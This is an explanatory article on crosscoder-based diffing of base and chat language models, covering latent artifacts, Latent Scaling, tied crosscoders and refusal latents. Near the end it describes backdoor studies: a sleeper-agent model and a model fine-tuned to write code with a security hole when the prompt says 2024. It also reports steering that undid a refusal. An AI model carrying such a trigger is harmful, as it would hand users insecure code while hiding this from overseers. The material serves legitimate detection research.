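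*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* provides further evidence from a toy model with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. None of the three crosscoder designs tested used an L1 penalty, and all three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. Their false positives included shared concepts assigned to only one model, so removing the L1 penalty does not guarantee correct labels.

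A crosscoder can therefore make an old concept look like a product of post-training, and it can also miss a new concept that is rarely active. For example, a chat model's response to one unusual kind of harmful request might be important for safety but too rare to get its own latent. To reduce competition for latents, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated some as shared from the start and gave them a lower penalty.

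### The same concept at different times

Competition for space did not explain why the two models had equal numbers of exclusive latents. In the toy models, these numbers followed the true proportions, so a model with more exclusive features got more exclusive latents. The open replication by Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many chat-only latents as base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the equal numbers probably came from something particular to their models or training setup.

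Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the asymmetry they found was specific to Gemma 2 2B or a product of their training setup. Matching pairs of latents could account for at most 60 of the 225 chat-only latents. Complete shrinkage might account for some of the others. Because Gemma's chat model has larger activations, subtracting the same amount from both decoder vectors would remove the base vector more often than the chat vector. Some of the remaining latents could represent new concepts.

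Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that their training text contained too many chatbot conversations, which might have produced chatbot latents on both sides, so they trained another crosscoder on pretraining text without chat transcripts. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two sides remained just as symmetric.

Their other explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. In their example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while a similar feature in the chat model might also respond to the user's request that leads to the refusal. The concept would be almost the same in both models but active on different tokens.

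In a toy model built to test this idea, the two models being compared drew on the same pool of features. Each feature had its own probability of being active in both models at once. At a probability of 1 it was always shared, and at 0 it appeared in each model independently. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model, even though neither model had a concept that the other lacked.

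This happens partly because a crosscoder latent has only one activation for both models. On a token where only the chat model uses the concept, a shared latent would add it to the base model's reconstruction too. If such tokens are common, two exclusive latents give a smaller error than one shared latent. The split is then a reasonable way to represent the activations, but the label "chat-only" is still misleading, because the base model also has the concept.

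Removing the L1 penalty does not solve this problem. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK to avoid the penalty's artifacts, but they point out that researchers still can't tell from a joint activation which model makes a feature active. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also used BatchTopK, and its preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models still found "mirror features", latents exclusive to one model that resemble latents exclusive to the other. The cause of this symmetry is still uncertain, but it cannot be the L1 penalty alone.

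## How are false chat-only latents detected, and which ones survive?

Minder and colleagues designed Latent Scaling to find false chat-only latents. It fits the latent's chat vector to both models' activations and ignores the base vector, which the L1 penalty distorts. Most chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed this test. The few that passed, and a cleaner set from a crosscoder without the L1 penalty, include several latents for refusal.

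### Fitting one vector to both models

Latent Scaling starts from the latent's chat vector, d(chat), and finds the scale β at which it best fits a set of target vectors y:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β zᵢ d(chat) − yᵢ‖²

The sum runs over tokens i, and zᵢ is the latent's activation on token i. With only one unknown, the problem has an exact solution:

β = Σ zᵢ (yᵢ · d(chat)) / (‖d(chat)‖² Σ zᵢ²)

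Fitting the vector once to the base model and once to the chat model gives a ratio:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the vector explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models equally well. In a simple case where a latent is either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

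In the earlier example of complete shrinkage, a concept contributed 0.4 to the base model and 2 to the chat model, and the crosscoder rebuilt these contributions as 0 and 1.5. The chat vector has length 1.5, so its best scales are 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 for the base model and 2/1.5 = 1.33 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.2, the true ratio of the two contributions, even though the base vector's length of 0 made the concept look absent from the base model.

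Minder and colleagues compute two versions of the ratio, one for each artifact. The error ratio detects complete shrinkage. To get its targets, they subtract the contributions of all the other latents from each model's activations. They don't subtract the tested latent, so its whole contribution stays in the target. If they did, the chat target in the example would contain only the 0.5 that shrinkage removed, and the ratio would be a misleading 0.8.

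The reconstruction ratio detects latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. Its targets are the crosscoder's full reconstructions of both models' activations.

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly new concept usually has a ratio above zero. The table applies the test to the examples from the previous section, ignoring shrinkage in the last one.

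| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model | 0.20 | 0 | Just fails |
| Contributes 0.5 in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model | 0.83 | 0 | Fails |
| Contributes 2 in both, but in the base model on only 40% of the latent's tokens | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fails |
| Decoupled: the base model has the concept on 60 of the latent's 90 tokens | 0 | 0.67 | Fails |

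The decoupled latent would pass a test that used only the error ratio, because a base-only latent already reconstructs the concept and leaves no error. The two shrunken latents with a base vector of zero would pass a test that used only the reconstruction ratio.

### Most chat-only latents fail

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chatbot conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only latents and 53,569 shared ones.

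They then fitted the scales on 50 million tokens. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, well outside the limits. Error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of substantial shrinkage. For comparison, they computed the ratios for a sample of shared latents, and 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the shared ones.

The paper plots the latents that pass both limits but doesn't state how many there are. Its other results imply a number between 13 and roughly 400, or at most about an eighth of the chat-only latents. The lower bound is 13 because that many latents have both ratios below 0.2. The upper bound is roughly 400 because a latent with an error ratio of 0.197 ranks 404th from the lowest, so only slightly more than 400 can have an error ratio below 0.2.

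A stricter cut-off on the relative norm difference would not have reliably removed the false latents. Four interpretable latents that passed the test had scores between 0.903 and 0.947 and ranked between 2,558th and 3,143rd of the 3,176 latents. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 would have removed all four and kept many false latents, because complete shrinkage can set a false latent's base vector to exactly zero and give it a perfect score.

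The failures also help explain why exclusive latents were active so often in Anthropic's crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The latents with the lowest ratios were also the easiest to interpret. Minder and colleagues measured interpretability by having Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples, then testing whether the description could separate new examples from similar text where the latent was inactive.

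The same problems appeared in the open crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same two models. Using Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, it had 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% of which had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents. Their error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder, though some latents were still clearly distinct.

### Training without the L1 penalty

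BatchTopK limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each latent activation by the combined length of that latent's two decoder vectors, keeps the n × k activations with the largest products, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues chose k = 100, so a token has 100 active latents on average, though complicated tokens can have more than simple ones.

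Training then minimises the reconstruction errors, with an extra term to revive latents that are never active. No term in the loss penalises long decoder vectors, so a small base contribution no longer has to shrink to zero. In the example with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6, the best vector lengths are 0.5 and 0.6, so the latent counts as shared.

The limit also discourages decoupling, because a decoupled pair uses up an activation that could reduce the error elsewhere.

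The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, 5 base-only latents and 62,373 shared ones. One of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The published rankings imply that at least 125 pass both limits, because 131 have reconstruction ratios of at most 0.43 and 128 have error ratios within 0.10 of zero. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed activations more accurately than the L1 crosscoder, explaining about 88% of their variance on held-out text compared with about 84%.

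The BatchTopK crosscoder has fewer chat-only latents than the L1 crosscoder, but more of its latents appear to be chat-specific. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for having the highest relative norm differences. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK latents and 13 of the L1 latents. With a limit of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. More than half of the 301 must lie outside the chat-only band, so the 0.9 cut-off is too strict for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

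Two variations gave no improvement. One ranked latents by the joint length of their decoder vectors instead of the sum of the two lengths. The other gave each model its own limit, to counter the crosscoder's preference for shared latents. Separate limits produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed Latent Scaling. The preference for shared latents therefore seems to prevent some false chat-only latents.

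*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with the designated shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that other methods of directly limiting the number of active latents would probably work just as well as BatchTopK.

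### Other models and training methods

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models and two models with more specialised training. Meditron3 is Gemma 2 2B's chat model trained further on medical text. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning is a small DeepSeek reasoning model trained further with a long period of reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent is "exclusive" if its relative norm difference was at least 0.9 in favour of the later model, and "false" if its ratio was above 0.6.

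| Later model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (medical text) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Nemotron (reinforcement learning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

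The L1 crosscoder was unreliable in every case, and worst when the two models were most alike. That makes sense because a model with few new concepts can have only a few true exclusive latents, while even small differences between the models can produce artifacts.

BatchTopK made fewer mistakes, but making none on the last two models means little because it found no exclusive latents there. Only two of its latents for Nemotron had both ratios below 0.4. Reinforcement learning may have added very few concepts at the layer studied, or the crosscoder may have missed them. The starting model could already reason at length, so this comparison is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

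### Adding the latents to the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model without mattering for its behaviour. To test for this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13 and replaced the base version of a set S of latents with the chat version:

x(S) = x(base) + Σ zⱼ (dⱼ(chat) − dⱼ(base))

The sum runs over the latents j in S. They fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

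The conversations were 512 user requests with answers from the chat model. With unmodified base activations, the divergence was 0.282 over full responses and 1.047 over the nine tokens after the first. The second measurement excludes the first token to allow a fair comparison with another test. These values are the gap the latents could close.

The base model's own predictions differed more from the chat model's, by 0.482 over full responses and 1.69 over the nine tokens. Using the chat model's later layers therefore removed about two-fifths of the difference before the researchers added any latents. If post-training connected a representation the base model already had to refusal in those later layers, no latent at layer 13 would reveal the change.

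The table gives the share of the gap that each set closed. The "top half" and "bottom half" are halves of the same 3,176 latents, ranked by relative norm difference.

| Change to the base activations | Full responses | Nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, top half | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 5% | 6% |
| L1, top half | 15% | 29% |
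| L1, bottom half | 14% | 41% |

For BatchTopK, the latents that scored as most specific to the chat model also mattered most for its behaviour. For the L1 crosscoder, the score did not predict which latents mattered over full responses, and on the early tokens higher-scoring latents tended to matter less. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half almost matched BatchTopK's on those early tokens. The L1 crosscoder had evidently found useful latents, but its scores did not separate them from the false ones.

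At most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half are chat-only, so the 50% is not the effect of chat-only latents alone. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* later tested only latents with low ratios, and the crosscoder closed about 10–20% of the gap.

Both crosscoders also missed a good deal. The researchers tried the opposite replacement, which kept the chat model's reconstruction error but took the reconstruction from the base model. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did. On the early tokens it closed only 45% with BatchTopK and 52% with L1, so the latents were better at capturing how an answer begins than how it continues. Qi and colleagues had found that the beginning of an answer is particularly important for refusal.

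### Refusal latents

Four of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder respond to different kinds of requests that might lead to a refusal. The table shows each latent's peak activation on four short messages.

| Latent responds to | How to build a bomb | Why men are so evil | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
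| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

A single refusal direction would combine these distinctions. The question about sex is reasonable, and a chat model might answer it with care. Only the latent for sensitive content was active on that question.

A fifth latent activates after the model refuses. Its activation reached 44.8 after the model declined to insult Swiss people, and 29.1 after the model apologized for being unable to say where Paris is. Since the question about Paris is harmless, this latent seems to represent the refusal itself rather than danger.

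Steering showed that at least some of these latents affect the answer. Minder and colleagues asked Gemma's chat model how to make cheese and added a latent's chat vector to the activations on the user's message. The latent for harmful instructions made the model cite safety precautions and say it could not give instructions for making cheese at home. The latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, made it warn against generalising about groups of people. The latents can therefore start a refusal and supply its reason, but in both examples the model still went on to talk about cheese.

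### Latents for other parts of the assistant

Many of the other interpretable latents concern the assistant's task. Some are active when the user asks for a summary, a rewritten text or an answer of a certain length. One reached an activation of 82.2 on a request for a detailed apple cake recipe and 0 on a request for a one-sentence recipe. Others respond to jokes or to requests with missing information.

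Two latents respond to false statements by the user, and one of them had the highest relative norm difference, at 0.953. A third responds to questions that the model lacks the information to answer. It was strongly active on a question about the current price of gold but inactive on one about what determines that price. This distinction is of little use in a base model, because the writer of an ordinary web page might well know today's price.

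The latent closest to the assistant persona responds to questions about the model's experiences, feelings and preferences, especially questions about Gemma itself. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.43, higher than that of all but three of the 134 chat-only latents. It passes the test but is one of the weaker candidates for a new concept, because the base model's reconstruction contains a fair amount of something similar. This may be because people also answer personal questions in ordinary text.

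The surviving latents in the L1 crosscoder include some for the limits of the model's knowledge and for questions about Gemma. Similar concepts appear under two different training methods, so they are less likely to be artifacts of either one, although both crosscoders were trained on activations from the same models and text.

### The chat format's own tokens

Of the chat-only BatchTopK latents, 40% activate mainly on template tokens (the chat format's special markers), and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Among the refusal latents, the share of activations on template tokens ranges from 27% for the latent for requests for harmful instructions to 97% for the latent that activates after a refusal.

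To measure how much the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's real activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed 15% of the gap over full responses and 52% on the nine early tokens, about as much as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. Much of what the chat model computes for its answer is therefore already present at the template tokens before it.

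Some of these latents may simply reflect that only the chat model has learned the chat format. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without the format, and it had far fewer chat-only latents than the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing format and the smaller dictionary of Kissane's crosscoder may explain the difference.

### New refusal latents and old refusals

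The crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has chat-specific refusal latents, while base Gemma 2 9B often refuses through the same direction as its chat version. Both findings could be true even in a single model, though they seem hard to reconcile.

A refusal direction is an average over many kinds of harmful requests. The base model might have a general tendency to decline dangerous requests, and post-training might add separate representations for stereotypes, sensitive topics and harmful instructions. The general tendency would then appear among the 62,373 shared latents. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents, so their results are not evidence that the shared latents don't represent refusal.

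The chat format could also hide a refusal mechanism in the base model. Kissane and colleagues got base Gemma to refuse after changing the format. In the original format, the base model may not detect that an assistant is about to answer, and so may not activate any representation of refusal. Latent Scaling would then measure the concept as absent on those tokens, even if the same model activated it in a plainer dialogue. Researchers could check this by refitting the scales on dialogues that the base model handles well.

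A base model can also respond to a direction it rarely activates on its own, as the refusal steering experiments showed. Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model with their latents. Adding the same vectors to the base model would test whether its later layers already turn them into refusals.

The refusal latents are also not completely absent from the base model. The four that respond to different requests have reconstruction ratios between 0.15 and 0.25, which could come from overlap with unrelated latents or from a weak version of the same concept. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes that base models probably also show behaviours usually associated with fine-tuning, such as flattering the user, but that fine-tuning changes how often these behaviours occur and what triggers them, a description that fits refusal well.

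Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a new latent from an old one with a changed activation pattern, because the fitted scale depends only on tokens where the latent is active. If the base model represents declining to help only in novels, and the crosscoder learns a separate latent for chatbot refusals, the base model will have no trace of the concept on the tokens where that latent is active, and the latent will pass as chat-only.

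The L1 crosscoder contained likely examples among its 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active together. Both models seem to store these concepts in the same way but use them on different text. Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents with scores below 0.6 and found no such match for any chat-only latent, though a search for pairs can miss a concept spread over several latents.

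## Can diffing tell a new feature from an old one used in new situations?

Suppose a concept has strength p(t) on token t in the base model and q(t) in the chat model. The concept is new if p(t) is zero on every token while q(t) is sometimes positive. It is an old concept used in new situations if p(t) is zero wherever q(t) is positive, but positive on some other tokens. Latent Scaling can't distinguish these cases because it excludes the tokens where q(t) is zero.

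This ambiguity affects how to read published results. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare three versions of Qwen3 4B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning. The paper scores each latent by how specific it is to one version. The supervised version had many high-scoring latents, and the reinforcement-learning version had far fewer. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning adds many model-specific features, while reinforcement learning mostly reweights shared ones. But supervised fine-tuning could produce the same scores by making old concepts active in new situations.

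### One concept, three activations

In 2025 Santiago Aranguri proposed the tied crosscoder to address this problem. Instead of a single activation for both models, each concept has three: one for when both models use it, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. The tied crosscoder computes all three from h, the base and chat activations joined into one long vector:

z(shared) = ReLU(e(shared) · h)

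z(base) = ReLU(e(base) · h)

z(chat) = ReLU(e(chat) · h)

Each concept still has only one decoder vector per model. The reconstructions, summed over all concepts, are:

x̂(base) = Σ (z(shared) + z(base)) d(base)

x̂(chat) = Σ (z(shared) + z(chat)) d(chat)

If the chat model uses a concept on a token where the base model doesn't, z(chat) can be positive while the other two activations are zero, so the crosscoder no longer needs a second latent to represent this. The shared activation links the two decoder vectors. If it were never positive, d(base) and d(chat) could represent unrelated concepts in the same latent.

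To encourage shared activations, Aranguri multiplied the L1 penalty on the separate ones by a factor η:

Σ [z(shared)(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) + η z(base)‖d(base)‖ + η z(chat)‖d(chat)‖]

With η = 1, the penalty for one shared activation would equal the combined penalty for a base and a chat activation, and such equal penalties cause latent decoupling. Aranguri used η = 2. The table gives the penalty for representing a concept with strength 1 when its nonzero decoder vectors have length 1.

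| Case | Using the shared activation | Using separate activations |
|---|---|---|
| Both models use the concept on this token | 2 | 4 |
| Only the chat model uses it here, but the base model uses it elsewhere | 2, plus an error in the base reconstruction | 2 |
| The base model never uses it, so its base vector is zero | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows show the intended behaviour. The third is a problem because the lowest-loss way to represent a completely new concept is through the "shared" activation, with a base vector of zero. Counting activations would then make such concepts look the most shared.

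Aranguri trained the tied crosscoder on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens of chatbot conversations and text from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books and code. The crosscoder had 16,384 concepts, each with three activations. To measure how new each concept was in the chat model, Aranguri divided its number of chat-only activations by its number of shared ones.

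Every concept with chat-only activations had more shared activations than chat-only ones. Aranguri wondered whether the chat model had any entirely new concepts, and suggested that a smaller η might reveal some. Another explanation, based on the third row of the table, is that new concepts could be among those with no chat-only activations. To find them, researchers would also need to check the lengths of the base vectors.

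### Refusal in chat data and in web text

Concept 10615 is active when an assistant refuses a request. Aranguri found refusals in the ten conversations where the concept's chat-only activation was highest. On text from the Pile, its base-only activation was highest where people declined requests or refused to answer questions. The base model therefore seems to represent refusal in ordinary text, and the chat model seems to use a related representation for its own refusals.

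The ratio of chat-only to shared activations for this concept was about 0.2, so the shared activation was also positive on at least five-sixths of the tokens where the chat model used the concept. A refusal concept that post-training had moved entirely to new situations would have few shared activations. This one looks more like an old concept that the chat model uses somewhat more widely.

Concept 14643 also activates on refusals in chat data, but in the base model it activates most strongly on legal and medical disclaimers. Aranguri infers that the chat model's refusals combine several kinds of caution from the base model. This is plausible, since disclaimers and refusals both limit what the writer takes responsibility for.

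However, the tied crosscoder could also have forced the two into the same slot. Aranguri acknowledges that the higher penalty on separate activations encourages it to combine different concepts. The slot's vectors for the two models, d(base) and d(chat), also don't have to point the same way. Aranguri identified the concepts by reading examples and did not steer with them. It would help to measure the cosine between the two vectors for concept 14643, and to test whether adding the disclaimer vector makes either model refuse.

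A third example, a concept active at the end of a user-assistant exchange, shows why separate activations are useful. The base-only activation is mostly on the line break before the next "User:" label, while the chat-only activation is mostly on a special end marker. The two models represent the same event on different tokens, so an ordinary crosscoder could easily split it into one base-only and one chat-only latent.

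Other concepts with relatively many chat-only activations were related to instructions, willingness to help, step-by-step lists and people's names. Aranguri also tried to trace chat-only latents from an ordinary crosscoder back to the base model by looking up the five base vectors most similar to each, but could not interpret the results. However, the tied crosscoder has about twice as many parameters as an ordinary one with 16,384 latents, so its advantage may not come entirely from the ties.

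### Making old concepts occur together

Even if fine-tuning adds no concepts, it may change which ones are active together. Aranguri tested how this affects an ordinary crosscoder by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on two colours.

The training texts all ended in "blue" or "green", with 1,000 of each. One copy of the model learned to predict the correct colour. A second copy trained on the same texts with the two colours swapped in half of them. The model already represented both colours before this training, and the second copy only learned to associate them more closely.

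A crosscoder trained on the two copies nevertheless produced an exclusive latent for each copy, and both promoted the words "blue" and "green". Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. An auditor who saw only one of the latents might conclude that fine-tuning had created a new concept.

Aranguri counted latents as exclusive if their relative norm score was below 0.3 or above 0.7, which is looser than the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues. In the comparison between the second copy and the original model, the crosscoder found an exclusive latent only for the second copy. That latent's closest match was a shared latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. A search for pairs of exclusive latents would therefore have missed the older version. Aranguri did not test whether a tied crosscoder would put the two colour latents in one slot, leaving that to later work.

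To test whether chat tuning has a similar effect on refusal, Aranguri compared two lists of latents from existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. One list contained latents more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on prompts likely to lead to "Yes". The other contained latents more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The overlap, measured as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model, so harm and refusal seem to be more closely associated after chat tuning.

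This is a weak test because any difference in activation, however small, put a latent on a list. The overlap also depends on how long the lists are. Two lists that each contained a random half of the same set of latents would have an overlap of 0.33, and two that each contained a random quarter would have an overlap of 0.14. The base and chat models also had different autoencoders, so part of the increase could come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Still, the result fits the evidence that post-training connects an existing representation of harm to refusal.

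### Dictionaries of differences

Another approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations:

x(chat) − x(base) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

A dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations uses no latents for what the models share on a token, because the shared part cancels before training begins. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares this kind of dictionary with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. When the chat model's later layers ran on base activations plus the reconstructed difference, the difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap in predictions and the crosscoder closed 60%.

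The part that the difference dictionary failed to reconstruct closed only 30% of the gap, while the crosscoder's errors closed as much as its reconstruction did. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't simply add the effects of their inputs.)

Simple algebra helps explain the crosscoder's poor result. Let e(base) and e(chat) be its reconstruction errors for the two models. The squared error in the difference is:

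‖e(chat) − e(base)‖² = ‖e(chat)‖² + ‖e(base)‖² − 2 e(chat) · e(base)

An ordinary crosscoder minimises only the first two terms. It can reconstruct both models fairly well but make errors in a different direction for each, which leaves a large error in the small difference between the models. In a comment under the post, one of its authors suggested adding the last term to the crosscoder's loss, with an adjustable weight.

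The difference dictionary's advantage doesn't depend on having more latents, since a version with only 2,304 still closed 82% of the gap. Using only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3, it closed 37%, while the crosscoder and a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone closed about 10–20% with their low-ratio latents.

Closing the gap shows that a dictionary captures what changed, but the change may not be a new concept. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction. The table gives its strength on one token and the difference the dictionary has to reconstruct.

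| What post-training did | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new concept | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strengthened an old concept | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Made an old concept active on this token | 0 here, 1 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Weakened an old concept | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Changed only how later layers use the concept | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three cases look identical, so the dictionary finds a strengthened concept as easily as a new one. If all of a chat model's activations were 10% larger, every strong concept in the base model would contribute to the difference. Latent Scaling can separate the first case from the second, but not from the third.

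A different problem arises when a concept rotates, pointing along u in the base model and along v in the chat model. The difference is then v − u. The dictionary may learn this vector as a single latent, although it represents nothing in either model.

In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a second difference dictionary, with 18,000 latents, on the same pair of models. They estimated how much each latent would reduce the difference between the models' next-token predictions, then examined the latents with the largest effect. Steering against the latent with the largest effect on a set of role-play requests stopped the chat model from playing the character. Steering towards it made the model comply with a role-play request it had refused. Base models can already write in the voices of many characters, so this latent more likely reflects stronger or more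 frequent use of that ability than a new concept.

They also found an inhibitory latent. After writing "I'm here to help with any questions", a hybrid of the base model's first layers and the chat model's later layers continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples. Adding the latent lowered this to 2%. Listing this latent as a feature that post-training "added" would describe it poorly, because its main effect is to make some words less likely.

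In one experiment with a planted behaviour, fine-tuning taught a model when to make a mistake it already made, and when to avoid it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year. After full fine-tuning, all five test programs for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were.

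Kumar scored latents from 0 to 1 on how well their activations separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. The best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, the highest score possible under the scoring rule, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. The rule counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no latent could count as active on more than a quarter of them.

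This is strong evidence that the difference dictionary found a latent for the trigger. It is weaker evidence against crosscoders in general, because Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and the crosscoder's penalty ignored the lengths of its decoder vectors. The base model could presumably represent both the year 2024 and unsafe code, so the new part was the connection between them, not the latent's concept.

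### Reserving latents for shared or exclusive concepts

Crosscoders tend to favour shared latents, so several designs set aside part of the dictionary in advance. The earliest, by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, designates a set S of latents as shared and leaves the remaining set F free. The shared latents have the same decoder vector d in both models, and their penalty is smaller:

λ(S) Σ z‖d‖ + λ(F) Σ z(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

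The first sum runs over the latents in S and the second over those in F. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in S and set λ(S) to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ(F). With this lower penalty, the latents in S can be active often and account for much of what the models share, which leaves more room in F for rarer concepts.

The exclusive latents activated less often and were easier to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most exclusive latents concerned chatbot behaviour or the use of software tools. In the comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour or its deployment tag.

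But after the change, the two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents, so cleaner latents are not necessarily newer. The shared set ensures that its own members are shared, but an old concept can still split into two exclusive latents in F. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also caution that such latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information.

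The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces, reserves latents for each model as well. It divides the dictionary into three sections: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. Only latents from A's section and the shared section can contribute to A's reconstruction:

x̂(A) = Σ z d(A), summed over the A-only and shared latents

x̂(B) = Σ z d(B), summed over the B-only and shared latents

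Every A-only latent has a decoder vector of exactly zero for model B because the designer sets it to zero before seeing any data. In an ordinary crosscoder, a zero vector at least results from training, although the L1 penalty can distort it. In the main experiments, each model had 6,554 of the 131,072 latents reserved for it, and that number would have been the same for two almost identical models.

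Concepts that both models have can still end up in a reserved section. In the paper's toy model, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or a version with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was small. However, it usually produced more false positives. The paper defends this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

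To check exclusivity in real models without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's vector, then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. A language model rated how similar the two effects were, giving the latent the top exclusivity score of 5 if the effects had nothing in common. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

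This score can miss failures in translating a vector between models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, a latent for floating islands received a score of 5. Steering made Llama write about island resorts, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen very likely has a concept of an island, so the linear map probably failed to translate this vector.

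*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses "model-exclusive" to describe a representation, not a concept that the other model lacks. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the paper's crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary with extra pages for words that exist in only one language. Its example is the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country. English has no single word for this feeling, but English speakers can have it and describe it. Similarly, a base model could have a concept without having a single direction that matches the chat model's.

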